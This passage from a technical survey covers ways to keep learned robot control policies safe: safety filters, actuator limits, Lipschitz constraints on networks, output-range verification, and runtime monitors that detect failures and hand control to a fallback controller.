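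This guarantee holds only if some permitted command satisfies the constraint. A robot controlled by velocity commands can in principle always satisfy it by standing still, but one controlled by acceleration commands may be moving too fast to stop in time. At 1 m/s, with a maximum deceleration of 4 m/s², a robot needs 12.5 centimetres to stop, so if the wall is 10 centimetres away, no permitted command will prevent a collision. *Geometric Acceleration Obstacles* (2026) notes that the quadratic program then has no solution, and replaces it with a softened version that violates the constraints as little as possible. *Safety-Critical Adaptive Impedance Control via Nonsmooth Control Barrier Functions* (2026) calculates how large an outside force on an arm can be before the arm's torque limits make such violations unavoidable.

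The calculation also depends on x. If a dead orientation sensor makes the policy respond as if the robot were upside down, a filter that reads the same sensor uses the same wrong reading.

A filter's corrections can also cause a policy to fail. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, tested this on a Franka arm that had to put red blocks in a box while a person took green ones from the same table. Without a filter, the policy completed the task in 77% of 30 trials but broke the safety rules in every trial. Success fell to 43% with a barrier-function filter, which steered the arm away from the person. With a second filter, which only slowed or stopped the arm along the policy's path, the success rate was 80% and the team recorded no violations.

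The arm's recorded paths suggest that the barrier filter did worse because it often pushed the arm into positions outside the training data, from which the policy struggled to recover. Slowing down didn't cause this problem because the policy's inputs were camera images and joint angles, not speeds. The team compared its own braking filter with only one barrier design, but the difference between 13 and 24 successes out of 30 is unlikely to be chance. Braking doesn't correct the policy's planned path, so if that path is wrong, the arm still follows it at a safe speed.

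### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter looks further ahead. At every step it searches for a sequence of N commands that stays close to the policy's plan while the predicted states and commands all remain permitted:

xᵢ₊₁ = F(xᵢ, uᵢ), with xᵢ in the safe set and uᵢ within the actuator limits, for i = 0 to N − 1

F is a model of how the robot moves. The controller carries out the first command and then repeats the search from the new state. Looking ahead lets the filter begin braking early enough, but the prediction is only as accurate as F.

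Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, tested predictive safety filters in 100 simulated parking scenarios. An ordinary filter, which followed the policy's single most likely plan, never reached a goal in the 50 scenarios where a wall blocked that plan. In the illustrated example, the car stopped near the wall and stayed there. Their own filter, which considers all of the policy's candidate plans together, reached a goal without a collision in 99 of the 100 scenarios when it used a two-second horizon. The simulated car could brake from 3 m/s to zero in one 0.1-second step, a deceleration of about three times gravity, so it could avoid a collision by stopping far more easily than a real car could.

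Robots in other experiments also stayed safe without finishing the task. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports that simulated quadrotors avoided collisions but ran out of time when the controller being filtered performed poorly. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), one filter kept a robot arm from spilling the contents of a bag but also kept it from lifting the bag.

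Prediction takes time, which matters for output blow-up. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) added a predictive filter to a walking policy on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The filter simulates the next few footsteps and, if it predicts a collision, searches for safer places to put the feet. On the real robot, each search took about 200 milliseconds for six footsteps ahead and about 400 for eight. The policy runs at 50 Hz, so it sends 10 to 20 actions during each search.

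The filter changes the footholds that the policy receives as input but doesn't check the joint targets that the policy sends to the motors. It could therefore help the robot avoid obstacles but couldn't catch a single enormous joint target. More computation didn't always help. In simulation, doubling the number of search rounds from three to six raised the average number of time steps in contact with an obstacle from 28.6 to 45.8, because the plans were out of date when they arrived. All runs on the real robot finished successfully, but the paper gives collision counts only for simulation. The team claims no formal guarantee.

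### Limits in the robot's own drive

The last check is in the robot itself. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* gives these limits for the joints of the seven-joint Franka Research 3 arm:

| Quantity | Joints 1–4 | Joints 5–7 |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity (rad/s) | 2.62 | 5.26, 4.18, 5.26 |
| Acceleration (rad/s²) | 10 | 10 |
| Jerk (rad/s³) | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Torque (Nm) | 87 | 12 |
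| Change in torque (Nm/s) | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If a joint-motion command breaks the velocity, acceleration or jerk limit, the robot aborts the motion immediately. A command of 20 rad/s would trigger this. Many ordinary commands from a policy would too, because a jump from rest to 0.05 rad/s within one millisecond is an acceleration of 50 rad/s². Software between the policy and the drive therefore has to smooth the commands.

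Smoothing can hide a fault that the drive would otherwise have caught. If a rate limiter receives a steady command of 20 rad/s, it raises its output at the permitted 10 rad/s² and holds it at the maximum, 2.62 rad/s. The joint reaches that speed in about a quarter of a second, and nothing triggers the drive to stop it until it nears the end of its range.

There the velocity limit shrinks. In the direction of a joint's upper stop, the permitted velocity is

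min(v_max, max(0, −v_offset + √(2·d·(q_max − q))))

where q is the joint's position, q_max the position of the stop, d a deceleration and v_offset a safety margin. For the first joint, d is 6 rad/s², v_offset is 0.66 rad/s and q_max is 2.90 radians. At 2.8 radians the limit is only 0.44 rad/s, and in the last 0.036 radian before the stop it is zero. A fixed clip at 2 rad/s therefore doesn't prevent an abort. Fraunhofer's *Joint velocity violation when at joint limits*, an issue report on remote control of such an arm, describes the resulting error, "motion aborted by reflex", and asks for a limit that varies with position because the software's fixed acceleration and jerk limits don't prevent it.

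Franka Robotics lists only one necessary condition for torque commands, a limit on their rate of change. The limit is 1,000 Nm/s, which lets a command rise from zero to the full 87 Nm in 87 milliseconds.

An abort is usually a good outcome for an arm fixed to a table. A humanoid whose motors stop in mid-stride will probably fall.

### Limits lost in software

Training software often applies the action limits outside the network, so an engineer who copies only the network loses them. In *Restored Policy gives action that is out of bound*, a thread on the Ray forum, a user reported that a trained policy produced actions outside the permitted range after being saved and reloaded, although the training program's own function for computing actions did not. According to the reply, the user had bypassed the larger algorithm object, which converts actions back to their real range.

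*Output between generated Policy and trained Agent different*, an unanswered question on a MathWorks forum, describes a similar problem. The user had specified actions between 0 and 1, but the exported function returned values between −1 and 1. The generated code only loaded the network and ran it.

A repair can put such an export's actions back in range and still be wrong. An exported value of 0 should become an action of 0 if the missing step was clipping, but 0.5 if it was rescaling. Both repairs keep every action between 0 and 1, so both would pass a range check. The user's four test outputs (0.9986 once and −1 three times) don't show which repair is right, because both give almost the same actions for those values. A better test is to run the original and exported programs on the same inputs, including some that produce mid-range actions, and compare the results in physical units.

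Sometimes the limits exist but are switched off. PlaCo, a robot-control library, disables velocity and torque limits by default, according to its documentation page *Joint, velocity and torque limits*. A final check in the motor driver would still apply after someone exports a policy or changes a library.

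## Limits placed on the network

Clipping and rate limits act on a command after the network has produced it. Engineers can also restrict the network itself by making its output change less sharply when its input changes, or prove before the robot moves that the output stays within a given range for a given set of inputs.

### Bounding the slope layer by layer

The largest singular value of a layer's weight matrix is the most that the layer can stretch any change in its input. ReLU and tanh never stretch a change. The stretching factors multiply from layer to layer, so for a network with weight matrices W₁ to Wₙ

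L ≤ σ_max(W₁) · σ_max(W₂) · … · σ_max(Wₙ)

Three layers with a largest singular value of 4 give a Lipschitz constant of at most 64.

The true constant, L, may be far lower than the product of the layers' constants, because one layer may shrink what another has stretched. For example, if the first layer multiplies signal A by 4 and deletes signal B, while the next deletes A and multiplies B by 4, the output never changes. L is then zero, but the product is 16.

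Spectral normalisation keeps each factor in this product below a limit k. Yin, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *TACO*, used it to train a policy for acrobatic flight on a 0.46-kilogram drone. After every training update, their software calculates each layer's largest singular value and scales the weights down if it exceeds k. For n layers, the bound from the raw readings to the final action is

kⁿ · ‖K_in‖ · ‖K_out‖

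where K_in and K_out rescale the inputs and outputs. The rescaling can easily dominate. Three layers at 1.5 give a bound of 3.4 for the network alone, but a normaliser with a σ of 0.001 raises it to about 3,400. The product also has to include the slope of any layer norm, which can reach 316 at PyTorch's default ε.

In simulation, Yin and colleagues placed the drone at its target position and varied only its heading. An unconstrained policy that received quaternions commanded full-speed turns in opposite directions at heading errors of −180 and 180 degrees, which are the same orientation. A constrained policy that received rotation matrices commanded no turn at either. Switching to rotation matrices without adding the constraint removed most of the jump between the two commands. A flaw of the constrained policy is that it gives a drone facing exactly backwards no command to turn around.

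On the real drone, the throttle fluctuated less under the constrained policy than under an unconstrained one. With the constrained policy, the drone also flew circles of 1.2 metres radius at up to 5 m/s and made 14 flips in a row. It held its commanded speed more accurately than a model predictive controller at all eight speeds, and its radius more accurately at seven of them. But the team gives no tracking scores for the unconstrained policy in real flight, so it is unknown whether the constraint helped or hurt tracking there.

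### Penalties on sampled states

A smoothness penalty makes steep responses costly during training without forbidding them. An influential example is CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), which Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*. It adds two terms to the training objective:

D(π(s_t), π(s_t+1)) and D(π(s_t), π(s̄_t))

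Here π(s) is the policy's action in state s, D is the distance between two actions, and s̄_t is a randomly disturbed copy of s_t. The first term discourages changes in action from one step to the next, and the second discourages different actions in almost identical states. On a real quadrotor, CAPS cut power consumption by almost 80%, and the trained policies consistently flew well enough to use.

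Neither term depends on the size of the action, so neither would penalize a policy that always commanded full thrust. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the Low-Level Control of a Quadrotor UAV* (2023) therefore adds a term that pulls each action toward a nominal value, such as the thrust needed to hover.

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, penalise the slope directly. They start from a strict limit on the slope in every state, but finding the steepest state is computationally intractable, so they replace the maximum with an average over states that the robot visits in training:

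penalty = λ · average of ‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖²

where π(a|s) is now the probability density of action a in state s, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For one input and one action, if the policy adds random noise of fixed standard deviation σ to a mean action m(s), the average over the noise works out as (m′(s)/σ)². The penalty therefore falls when the policy becomes less steep, but it also falls if training can increase the noise.

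The average gain can be low even when the gain at a few states is dangerously high. If 999 sampled states have a gain of 1 and one has a gain of 100, the mean squared gain is about 11, the same as for a policy with a gain of 3.3 everywhere. The average also leaves out states that never occur in training. Spectral normalisation bounds the gain at every state, because its bound depends only on the weights.

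The penalty does smooth ordinary behaviour. In simulated humanoid walking, Chen and colleagues found that it reduced action jitter, the third derivative of the action over time, from 42.2 without any smoothing to 3.2. The task score fell by about 10%, from 28.9 to 26.0. Conventional smoothness rewards gave a jitter of 5.7 and a score of 26.6. The team also ran its policies on several real humanoids, including the Unitree H1.

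Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) later reported a less favourable result for the gradient penalty in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*. In simulation, a policy trained with their own version of the penalty got a task score of 30.7, against 39.0 for a policy with only a simple penalty on action changes. Also penalising changes in the rate of change gave a score of 36.0 and smoother leg actions than the gradient penalty did. The gradient penalty was a competing method in this study, so the team may have tuned it less carefully. The mean velocity error was 0.28 m/s with both the gradient penalty and the simple one, so the large gap in their scores is hard to interpret.

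*Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2025) applies spectral normalisation to humanoid walking. Simulated motors often respond instantly and have no torque limit, so a policy can learn to rely on abrupt torque changes that real motors can't produce.

Both approaches remain in use. *DAMP* (2026) trains a humanoid with the gradient penalty, and *POISE* (2026) smooths the critic, the network that scores actions during training, instead of the policy. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that methods with separate penalties for changes in action over time and between nearby states have no clear rule for balancing the two.

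### What a slope limit leaves open

If a policy has a Lipschitz constant L, its output at a distance d from a familiar input differs from its output at that input by at most L·d. A small L works well against steep responses. With L = 2, the policy that moved its target by 0.8 radian when the tilt changed by 0.002 could move it by at most 0.004 radian.

Far from the data, the same limit allows a very large action. In the earlier waist-joint example, a small movement became a normalised input of 50. A policy with L = 2 in normalised units could then change its output by up to 100, which an action scale of 0.25 converts to 25 radians, about four full turns. The tilt-correcting network from the earlier example, which has L = 2.5, does grow as fast as its limit permits, with its output changing by 22.5 between x = 1 and x = 10.

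Lowering the slope limit L until the output is safe at x = 10 would prevent the policy from responding correctly on the training data. The network outputs zero at x = 0, so keeping its output within 1.5 at x = 10 through the slope limit alone requires L = 0.15. The correct response on the training data has a slope of −1.5, which is ten times as steep. Clipping the output could keep it within the same range without changing the response to ordinary inputs.

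### When the task needs a sharp response

A policy cannot balance a robot if the limit on its slope, L, is too low. In the one-number model of a falling robot, the policy must cancel growth of 20% per step. If L is 0.1, the distance between any two trajectories still grows by at least 10% per step, so no policy that uses only the current state can stabilise the robot.

In *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, He and Nakamura (2026) found that a Lipschitz constant of 2.0 was close to the lowest that worked for their Unitree G1 policy. Reducing it further made the control unstable.

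A policy that steers around obstacles has the same difficulty. In the earlier example, the hand needs a gain of 40 to pass the post as demonstrated. With L = 10, the switch from 0.4 m/s left to 0.4 m/s right has to spread over a change of at least 0.08 m in the post's position, instead of 0.02 m. If the response is symmetric, the hand moves sideways at no more than 0.1 m/s when the post is 0.01 m off its path, a quarter of the speed in the demonstrations.

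Experiments show the same trade-off:

- On a manipulation task in *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026), a strong CAPS penalty gave slightly lower jerk than the paper's own method but reduced the success rate to 73.3%.
- *ZAPS-DA* (2026), a method for smoothing the actions of a simulated driver, increased crashes because it weakened the sharp braking that the policy used near other cars.
- *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) cut a measure of roughness by 89.5% on a simulated hopping robot, at a small cost in task score. The paper suggests that the method smoothed too much where the robot needed rapid changes.

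Some methods try to restrict only the unwanted changes. Grad-CAPS penalises changes in the rate of change, so the actions 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 incur no penalty, whereas CAPS penalises each step between them. In *Athena-WBC* (2026), a study of whole-body humanoid control, CAPS gave the most accurate tracking and Grad-CAPS gave smoother actions. In *LipsNet* (2023), Song, Duan and colleagues attribute fluctuating actions to a high Lipschitz constant, but let the constant adapt instead of fixing it.

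Panchal and colleagues train with acceleration limits of 600 rad/s² for the legs, which must react to the ground, and only 20 rad/s² for the arms. A simulated run becomes more likely to end early as any joint approaches or exceeds its limit, so the policy learns to stay below it. On a real G1, this cut the arms' action rate from 0.25 rad/s with smoothness rewards to 0.10 rad/s and left the legs' rate almost unchanged, at 1.03 instead of 1.04 rad/s. Because the limits apply only during training, they don't bound the finished network's output, and in simulation the policy still exceeded them in 0.1% to 0.2% of steps.

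He and Nakamura instead made the penalty depend on the direction of the response. If a policy sends joint targets to a PD controller with an action scale α, the effective stiffness of a single joint is

K_eq = Kp(1 − απ′)

where π′ is the slope of the policy's action with respect to the joint angle. With α = 0.25 and slopes between −2 and 2, a knee with a Kp of 300 can have a stiffness anywhere from 150 to 450. Tightening the limit toward zero brings the stiffness to 300, never reliably below it. To make the joint softer, π′ has to be positive, so that the target moves with the joint when something pushes it. The team's penalty therefore applies to K_eq, which lets training ask for a joint softer than its PD controller.

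In simulation, the penalty reduced action jitter by about a quarter compared with a policy without it. Tracking rewards were very similar, but joint velocities became more jittery. On the real G1, the team dropped a 2.5-kilogram weight tied by a rope to the robot's hand, and the hand settled in 1.2 seconds instead of 2.4. The comparison policy had weakened smoothness rewards and no penalty on action jitter, so the gain over a well-tuned conventional policy could be smaller.

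### Proving a range of outputs

A proof that a network's outputs stay within a range starts from a box, which gives a lower and an upper limit for every input. The simplest method carries these intervals through the network. To find the lower limit of a weighted sum, it uses the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight. A ReLU turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

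The tilt network can serve as an example in the form

f(x) = 1.5·max(0, −x) − 1.5·max(0, x) + 4·max(0, x − 0.9)

For x between −1 and 1, the three ReLUs lie between 0 and 1, 0 and 1, and 0 and 0.1. The lowest possible sum is −1.5 and the highest is 1.5 + 0.4 = 1.9. The same calculation for a wider box gives much wider limits:

| Box for x | Limits from intervals | True range of f |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −1.5 to 1.9 | −1.35 to 1.5 |
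| −10 to 10 | −15 to 51.4 | −1.35 to 21.4 |

The limits are always valid, but they can be loose because the interval method does not track how signals depend on each other. For example, max(0, x) − max(0, x) is zero for every x. If x lies between 0 and 1, so does each term, and the interval method shows only that the difference is between −1 and 1.

Cutting the box in half reduces the error. The limits become −0.5 and 0.5 on each half, and −0.01 and 0.01 on each piece if the box is cut into 100 equal pieces. This is practical for one input, but cutting each of 48 inputs in half once would produce about 280 trillion boxes.

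Tighter methods keep track of how each signal depends on the inputs. When x is between 0 and 1, both ReLUs stay on, so the program can replace them with x and get x − x = 0 exactly. If x lies between −1 and 1, a ReLU may be on or off, and the program encloses it between two straight lines:

x/2 ≤ max(0, x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

The upper line minus the lower line is 1/2, so the difference between the two terms must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, a range half as wide as the one from intervals. The program can then branch, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. Both terms are 0 when x is below zero and equal x when x is above zero, so their difference is exactly zero in each case.

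At worst, branching doubles the number of cases for each ReLU that can switch within the box. Verifiers avoid most of this work by dropping a case as soon as its limits are tight enough for the proof.

The width of the box therefore matters as much as the size of the network. The ACAS Xu networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, a standard early test for verifiers, have 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs. Later verifiers have handled image classifiers with millions of parameters, but only for small changes to a given image. The G1 policy of Panchal and colleagues has 896 hidden units, so verifying it over a narrow box around one posture is realistic, but a single proof covering every possible set of sensor readings would be much harder. Its units use the ELU activation, which curves below zero, so the straight-line method still works, but splitting units into "on" and "off" no longer makes the result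 exact.

### What a range proof leaves out

A proof covers only the inputs in its box. Proving that the output stays between −1.5 and 1.9 for x between −1 and 1 doesn't rule out the output of 21.4 at x = 10. To protect against a broken sensor, an engineer has to include its readings in the box or clip the inputs to the box. The proof should also include the normaliser and the conversion to physical units, because a wrong statistic in either can invalidate it.

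A range proof also doesn't cover how the robot moves in response to an action. The walking policy that bends a supporting knee could have all its actions proven within range and still make the robot fall. Ruling out the fall requires a model of the robot's motion and limits on its future states as well as its actions.

The limits from such a calculation quickly become too loose. In the one-number model with u = −0.7x, the deviation halves at every step. If a program calculates the intervals for x and u separately, it adds the sizes of the two terms, 1.2 and 0.7, so a deviation between −1 and 1 becomes one between −1.9 and 1.9. After ten steps the calculated limit is 613, although the true deviation is at most 0.001. Combining the terms into 0.5x before calculating the interval gives the right answer. For a real robot with contacts and friction, the result also depends on how well the model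 matches the machine.

### Policies built to be affine near a boundary

Designers can make the proof easier by choosing the shape of the policy in advance. Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024), in *POLICEd RL*, make the policy affine, meaning a linear function plus a constant, in a buffer region just before a boundary that the robot must not cross. The constraint has the form

Cs ≤ d

where s is the robot's state, C is a row of fixed numbers and d is the limit. The buffer contains the states for which Cs lies between d − r and d, where r is its width. If Cs never increases inside the buffer, a robot that starts on the safe side can't get through.

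The training method makes a ReLU network affine in one region by adding an extra bias to every layer so that each ReLU stays either on or off throughout that region. The trained network runs as fast as an ordinary one because it only has to store the adjusted biases.

Suppose a robot in a corridor must stop before 0.9 metre, and a buffer 2 metres wide runs from 0.8 to 0.9 metre. The policy outputs a forward velocity that depends on the robot's position along and across the corridor. If this velocity is an affine function of position within the buffer, it is highest at one of the four corners. Velocities of −0.1 m/s at the two corners at 0.8 metre and −0.3 m/s at the two at 0.9 metre therefore mean that it is negative everywhere in the buffer, so checking the four corners is enough. However, a box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, so a policy with ten inputs already requires 1,024 checks.

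The robot's motion is rarely affine, so the method also needs an estimate of how far the motion departs from affine in the buffer. The basic theory assumes deterministic motion and a model that matches the robot exactly. It handles one affine constraint on a quantity whose rate of change the action controls directly, such as position under velocity commands. It doesn't cover a position limit on a robot that receives torques, because momentum can carry the robot forward after the torque reverses. Bouvier and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a pendulum and a seven-joint arm.

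Output blow-up can break this guarantee when it starts outside the buffer, where the network is unconstrained. The theory assumes that the policy responds continuously, but a real policy might update 50 times a second. If a bad input made the corridor robot command 20 m/s at 0.79 metre, and its motors could deliver that speed, the robot would travel 0.4 metre before the next update and jump over the whole buffer. The buffer has to be wider than the distance the robot can cover in one step, so the policy still needs a limit on the size of its action. A faulty position sensor is harder to guard against, because it can report a position outside the buffer while the robot is inside it.

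## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and handing over control

Limits on the action or the network apply equally to familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A runtime monitor is meant to distinguish the two. It calculates a score while the policy runs and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A fallback controller, which may simply stop the robot, then takes over. Engineers use several imperfect scores because there is no exact measure for unfamiliar inputs, unlike for singularities, where the smallest singular value of an arm's Jacobian gives exact warning.

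### What a monitor can measure

The monitor that needs the least computation checks each sensor separately. It compares every reading with the lowest and highest values in the training data, rejects NaN, and can test properties that every working sensor's readings must have. For example, an orientation quaternion must have length 1, so four zeros from a dead inertial measurement unit fail immediately. The checks have to run on the raw readings, before normalisation or clipping changes them. They cause a delay of one control step, or 20 milliseconds at 50 Hz. A frozen sensor takes longer to detect because its value looks normal. A test for ten identical readings in a row takes 0.2 seconds and has to make an exception for joints that are meant to be still.

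Range checks miss readings that are normal individually but impossible together. Suppose a robot's two knees nearly always bent together in training, and that their readings, rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, had a correlation of 0.99. A reading of 1 for one knee and −1 for the other passes both range checks. The Mahalanobis distance detects it:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

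μ is the mean of the training data and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the signals vary together. The distance is 1.0 when both knees read 1, and 14 when one knee reads 1 and the other reads −1.

For camera images, monitors usually measure distance between the network's features instead of between pixels. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that compresses the features, sorts the training examples into 64 clusters and measures how far a new observation lies from the nearest cluster centre. This takes one pass through the image network and a quick lookup, but it can't distinguish a harmless change of scene from a dangerous one. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), two simulated robots tried to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes. The policy succeeded in 41% of these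 runs, but all three feature-distance monitors raised an alarm in every run.

A density model estimates how common an observation is in the training data. Xu and colleagues propose using a network that learns to transform training observations into standard random noise. Unfamiliar observations should land further from the centre of the noise distribution than familiar ones, so the score is the squared length of the transformed vector. For a single signal with a bell-shaped distribution, the transformation is the normaliser's (x − μ)/σ. The waist joint's normalised value of 50 would then score 2,500, compared with an average of 1.

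Adding up many inputs can hide a fault in one of them. With 48 independent inputs, the score has a mean of 48 and a standard deviation of about 10. A sensor five standard deviations from its own mean adds about 25 to the score, which is only 2.5 of the score's standard deviations. With 512 image features, the same fault would add less than one standard deviation, so checks on single sensors remain useful alongside a density model. The density model is also a trained network, so its score is not guaranteed to be high on every strange input. In the team's tests, each score took 33 to 40 milliseconds to compute on a graphics card, or about two control steps at 50 Hz.

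Engineers can also train several policies from different random starts and use their disagreement as a signal of unfamiliar input. ReLU policies that agree on the training data may continue with different slopes beyond it, so their disagreement tends to grow with distance from that data. But the disagreement vanishes when all the policies make the same mistake. Suppose three policies pass their final values through tanh, with limits of ±2 rad/s. If a bad input produces final values of 5, 12 and 40, all three policies command 2.00 rad/s. Measuring the disagreement before the tanh step would reveal this fault, but it would not help with unfamiliar images that make every policy drift toward the same average action.

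The delay is one control step if the computer can run all the policies in time. Drawing several actions from a single policy takes less compute, but the spread of those actions measures something different, because a policy may have learned that several different actions are acceptable. In the box-closing task, a monitor that used this spread detected only about a quarter of the failures.

### Comparing successive plans

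When a policy uses action chunking, a monitor can also check it by comparing consecutive plans where they overlap. If the policy plans 16 actions, carries out 8 and then plans again, the last 8 actions of the old plan cover the same period as the first 8 of the new one.

Agia and colleagues call their version STAC, for statistical measures of temporal action consistency. It draws a batch of plans at each planning step and compares the two distributions, because single plans can differ by chance. A policy that passes an obstacle on the left or the right with equal probability may produce one plan of each kind without any change in its probabilities. STAC adds up the distances over the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold:

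total = D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + …

where each D is the distance between two successive distributions of plans. The total can reveal slight jitter that persists, but a slow run can also build up a high total without any fault.

STAC caught 99% of the failures in the box-closing task and gave false alarms in 6% of the successful runs. It works less well when the policy fails consistently, because a policy that repeats the same action at every step, such as full speed in one direction, produces plans that agree perfectly. In simulated tests with mostly consistent failures, STAC caught only 44%.

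To catch the rest, the team showed a video of the run to a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, and asked it whether the robot was making progress. Sentinel, the combined system, raises an alarm if either part does. It caught 93% of the consistent failures, with a 7% increase in false alarms. On a real robot pushing a chair, it caught all 10 failures and gave one false alarm in 10 successful runs, while STAC alone caught 8 failures. The vision-language model took an average of 14 seconds to respond, which is 700 control steps at 50 Hz. That may be fast enough for a stalled robot, but it is too slow for a thrashing one.

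### Setting the threshold

A false-alarm rate that looks tiny for one step can produce too many alarms over a working day. At 50 Hz, a rate of 0.1% per step gives 0.001 × 50 = 0.05 false alarms per second, or one every 20 seconds on average. If 48 separate range checks each had that rate and their errors rarely coincided, the robot would get more than two false alarms per second. Limiting the robot to one false alarm in eight hours requires an overall rate of about 7 in 10 million steps. Estimating a rate that low takes far more than eight hours of normal data.

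The calculation gives an average, and real alarms tend to cluster because successive readings are similar. Many designers therefore set the threshold for whole runs. They record the highest score in each of a set of successful calibration runs and choose a threshold that a new successful run will rarely exceed. This is a form of conformal prediction, which assumes nothing about the shape of the score's distribution but does assume that the new run comes from the same conditions as the calibration runs.

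With 50 calibration runs, a threshold at the second-highest score limits the chance of a false alarm in a new run to 2/51, or about 4%. Agia and colleagues had only ten runs for the chair task, so even a threshold at the highest score would limit that chance only to 1/11, or about 9%. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 runs.

These guarantees don't limit missed failures, so a monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy all of them. They also don't give the probability that an alarm is genuine, although *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection in general-purpose robot policies, describes an alarm at a 5% setting as declaring failure with 95% nominal confidence. For example, if a policy fails in 20 of 1,000 runs, a monitor that catches 75% of failures and gives false alarms in 5% of successes produces 15 genuine alarms and 49 false ones. Only 23% of its alarms are genuine.

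The guarantee also fails to hold in unfamiliar conditions, where the monitor matters most. Xu and colleagues tested real robots on a crumpled towel and on a towel of a new colour. With thresholds set from successful runs in ordinary conditions, some monitors flagged nearly every successful run in the new ones. Thresholds set from successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but this requires running the robot in those conditions first.

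### Monitors from 2025 and 2026

Two later monitors differ mainly in whether they need examples of failure. Xu and colleagues' FAIL-Detect learns only from successes. Its threshold changes during the task, so a score that is normal during a difficult grasp can trigger an alarm during an easy movement. The team compared nine scores on four simulated tasks and two tasks with a real two-armed robot. In some simulated runs, they raised the camera by 10 cm partway through.

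Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. The best result was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures use whichever score did best in each setting, which an engineer wouldn't know in advance. The new density score was the most consistent, but the team observed that learned scores sometimes relied on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, rather than the images.

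STAC performed worse in this comparison than in its original tests. It took 1.45 seconds per step with 256 sampled plans, and it usually raised an alarm only after a successful run would have finished. The tasks were different and the team left out the vision-language model, so the results don't contradict those of Agia and colleagues.

*SAFE* trains a small network as a monitor, using both successful and failed runs. The network predicts failure from the last layer of a vision-language-action model, a large policy that follows written instructions, and adds less than a millisecond per step. It was tested on a real Franka arm with 780 labelled runs, 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks. Collecting this many failures is practical when an arm drops objects, but much less so when a humanoid falls.

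On simulated tasks absent from the monitor's training, the better version had a 78% chance of giving a randomly chosen failed run a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one. The figure was 74% for the best alternative and 71% for the density score from FAIL-Detect. Each team's method did best in its own tests, so the ranking may depend on whether the monitor has to cover one task or many.

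Neither study shows much warning time. In FAIL-Detect's examples, the alarms came as the gripper lost its hold or as a fold failed. The curves in *SAFE* suggest that alarms can come before a person would judge the run a failure, but in its real-arm examples the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped. Agia and colleagues say their monitor detects failures as they occur and isn't designed to predict them.

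*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) describes a monitor that compares camera observations with stored demonstrations, then tries to reduce false alarms by using a vision-language model to dismiss anomalies that don't threaten the task. Both stages must detect a problem to raise an alarm, whereas Sentinel needs only one of its two detectors to respond. If two independent detectors each catch 90% of failures and give false alarms in 10% of successful runs, accepting either alarm catches 99% of failures but gives false alarms in 19% of successful runs. Requiring both catches 81% of failures and gives false alarms in 1% of successful runs.

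All of these studies count task failures such as dropped objects and bad folds, so their detection rates may not apply to output blow-up. An enormous action caused by one bad reading may be easier to detect, because a range check can catch it in a single step, but a policy that saturates smoothly may be harder to detect.

### Bayesian Controller Fusion

A monitor can shift control gradually instead of switching abruptly from one controller to another. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (Rana, Dasagi and colleagues, 2021) blended a learned policy with a classical controller at every step and gave more weight to whichever had lower uncertainty.

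They trained an ensemble of ten policies with SAC. Each policy i outputs a mean action mᵢ and a standard deviation sᵢ for each motor. The ensemble's action m_p is the average of the means, and its variance is

s_p² = average of (sᵢ² + mᵢ²) − m_p²

The ensemble's variance equals the average variance of the individual policies plus the variance among their means, so it rises when the policies disagree. For the classical controller, the team added simulated sensor noise to its inputs and calculated the mean m_c and standard deviation s_c of the resulting actions. They set a minimum for s_c, because otherwise a controller that always outputs the same action would get all the weight.

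Multiplying the two bell curves gives another bell curve, with mean

m = (s_c² m_p + s_p² m_c)/(s_p² + s_c²)

and variance s_p² s_c²/(s_p² + s_c²). The robot draws its action from this curve.

Suppose the policy outputs 0.8 of full speed, the classical controller outputs −0.2, and s_c is 0.3. If the ensemble's outputs are close together, with s_p = 0.1, the policy gets 90% of the weight and the mean action is 0.70. If s_p rises to 0.9, the policy's weight falls to 10% and the mean is −0.10.

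The team tested this on a seven-joint Franka Panda arm. The classical controller moved the hand straight toward a goal, using the pseudoinverse of the Jacobian. The policy also had to keep manipulability high along the way. It trained in simulation with goals from only one part of the workspace, and the test on the real arm used goals from the whole workspace:

| Controller on the real arm | Success | Average manipulability |
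|---|---|---|
| Classical controller | 98.2% | 0.063 |
| Policy alone | 78.6% | 0.080 |
| Fusion | 98.2% | 0.084 |

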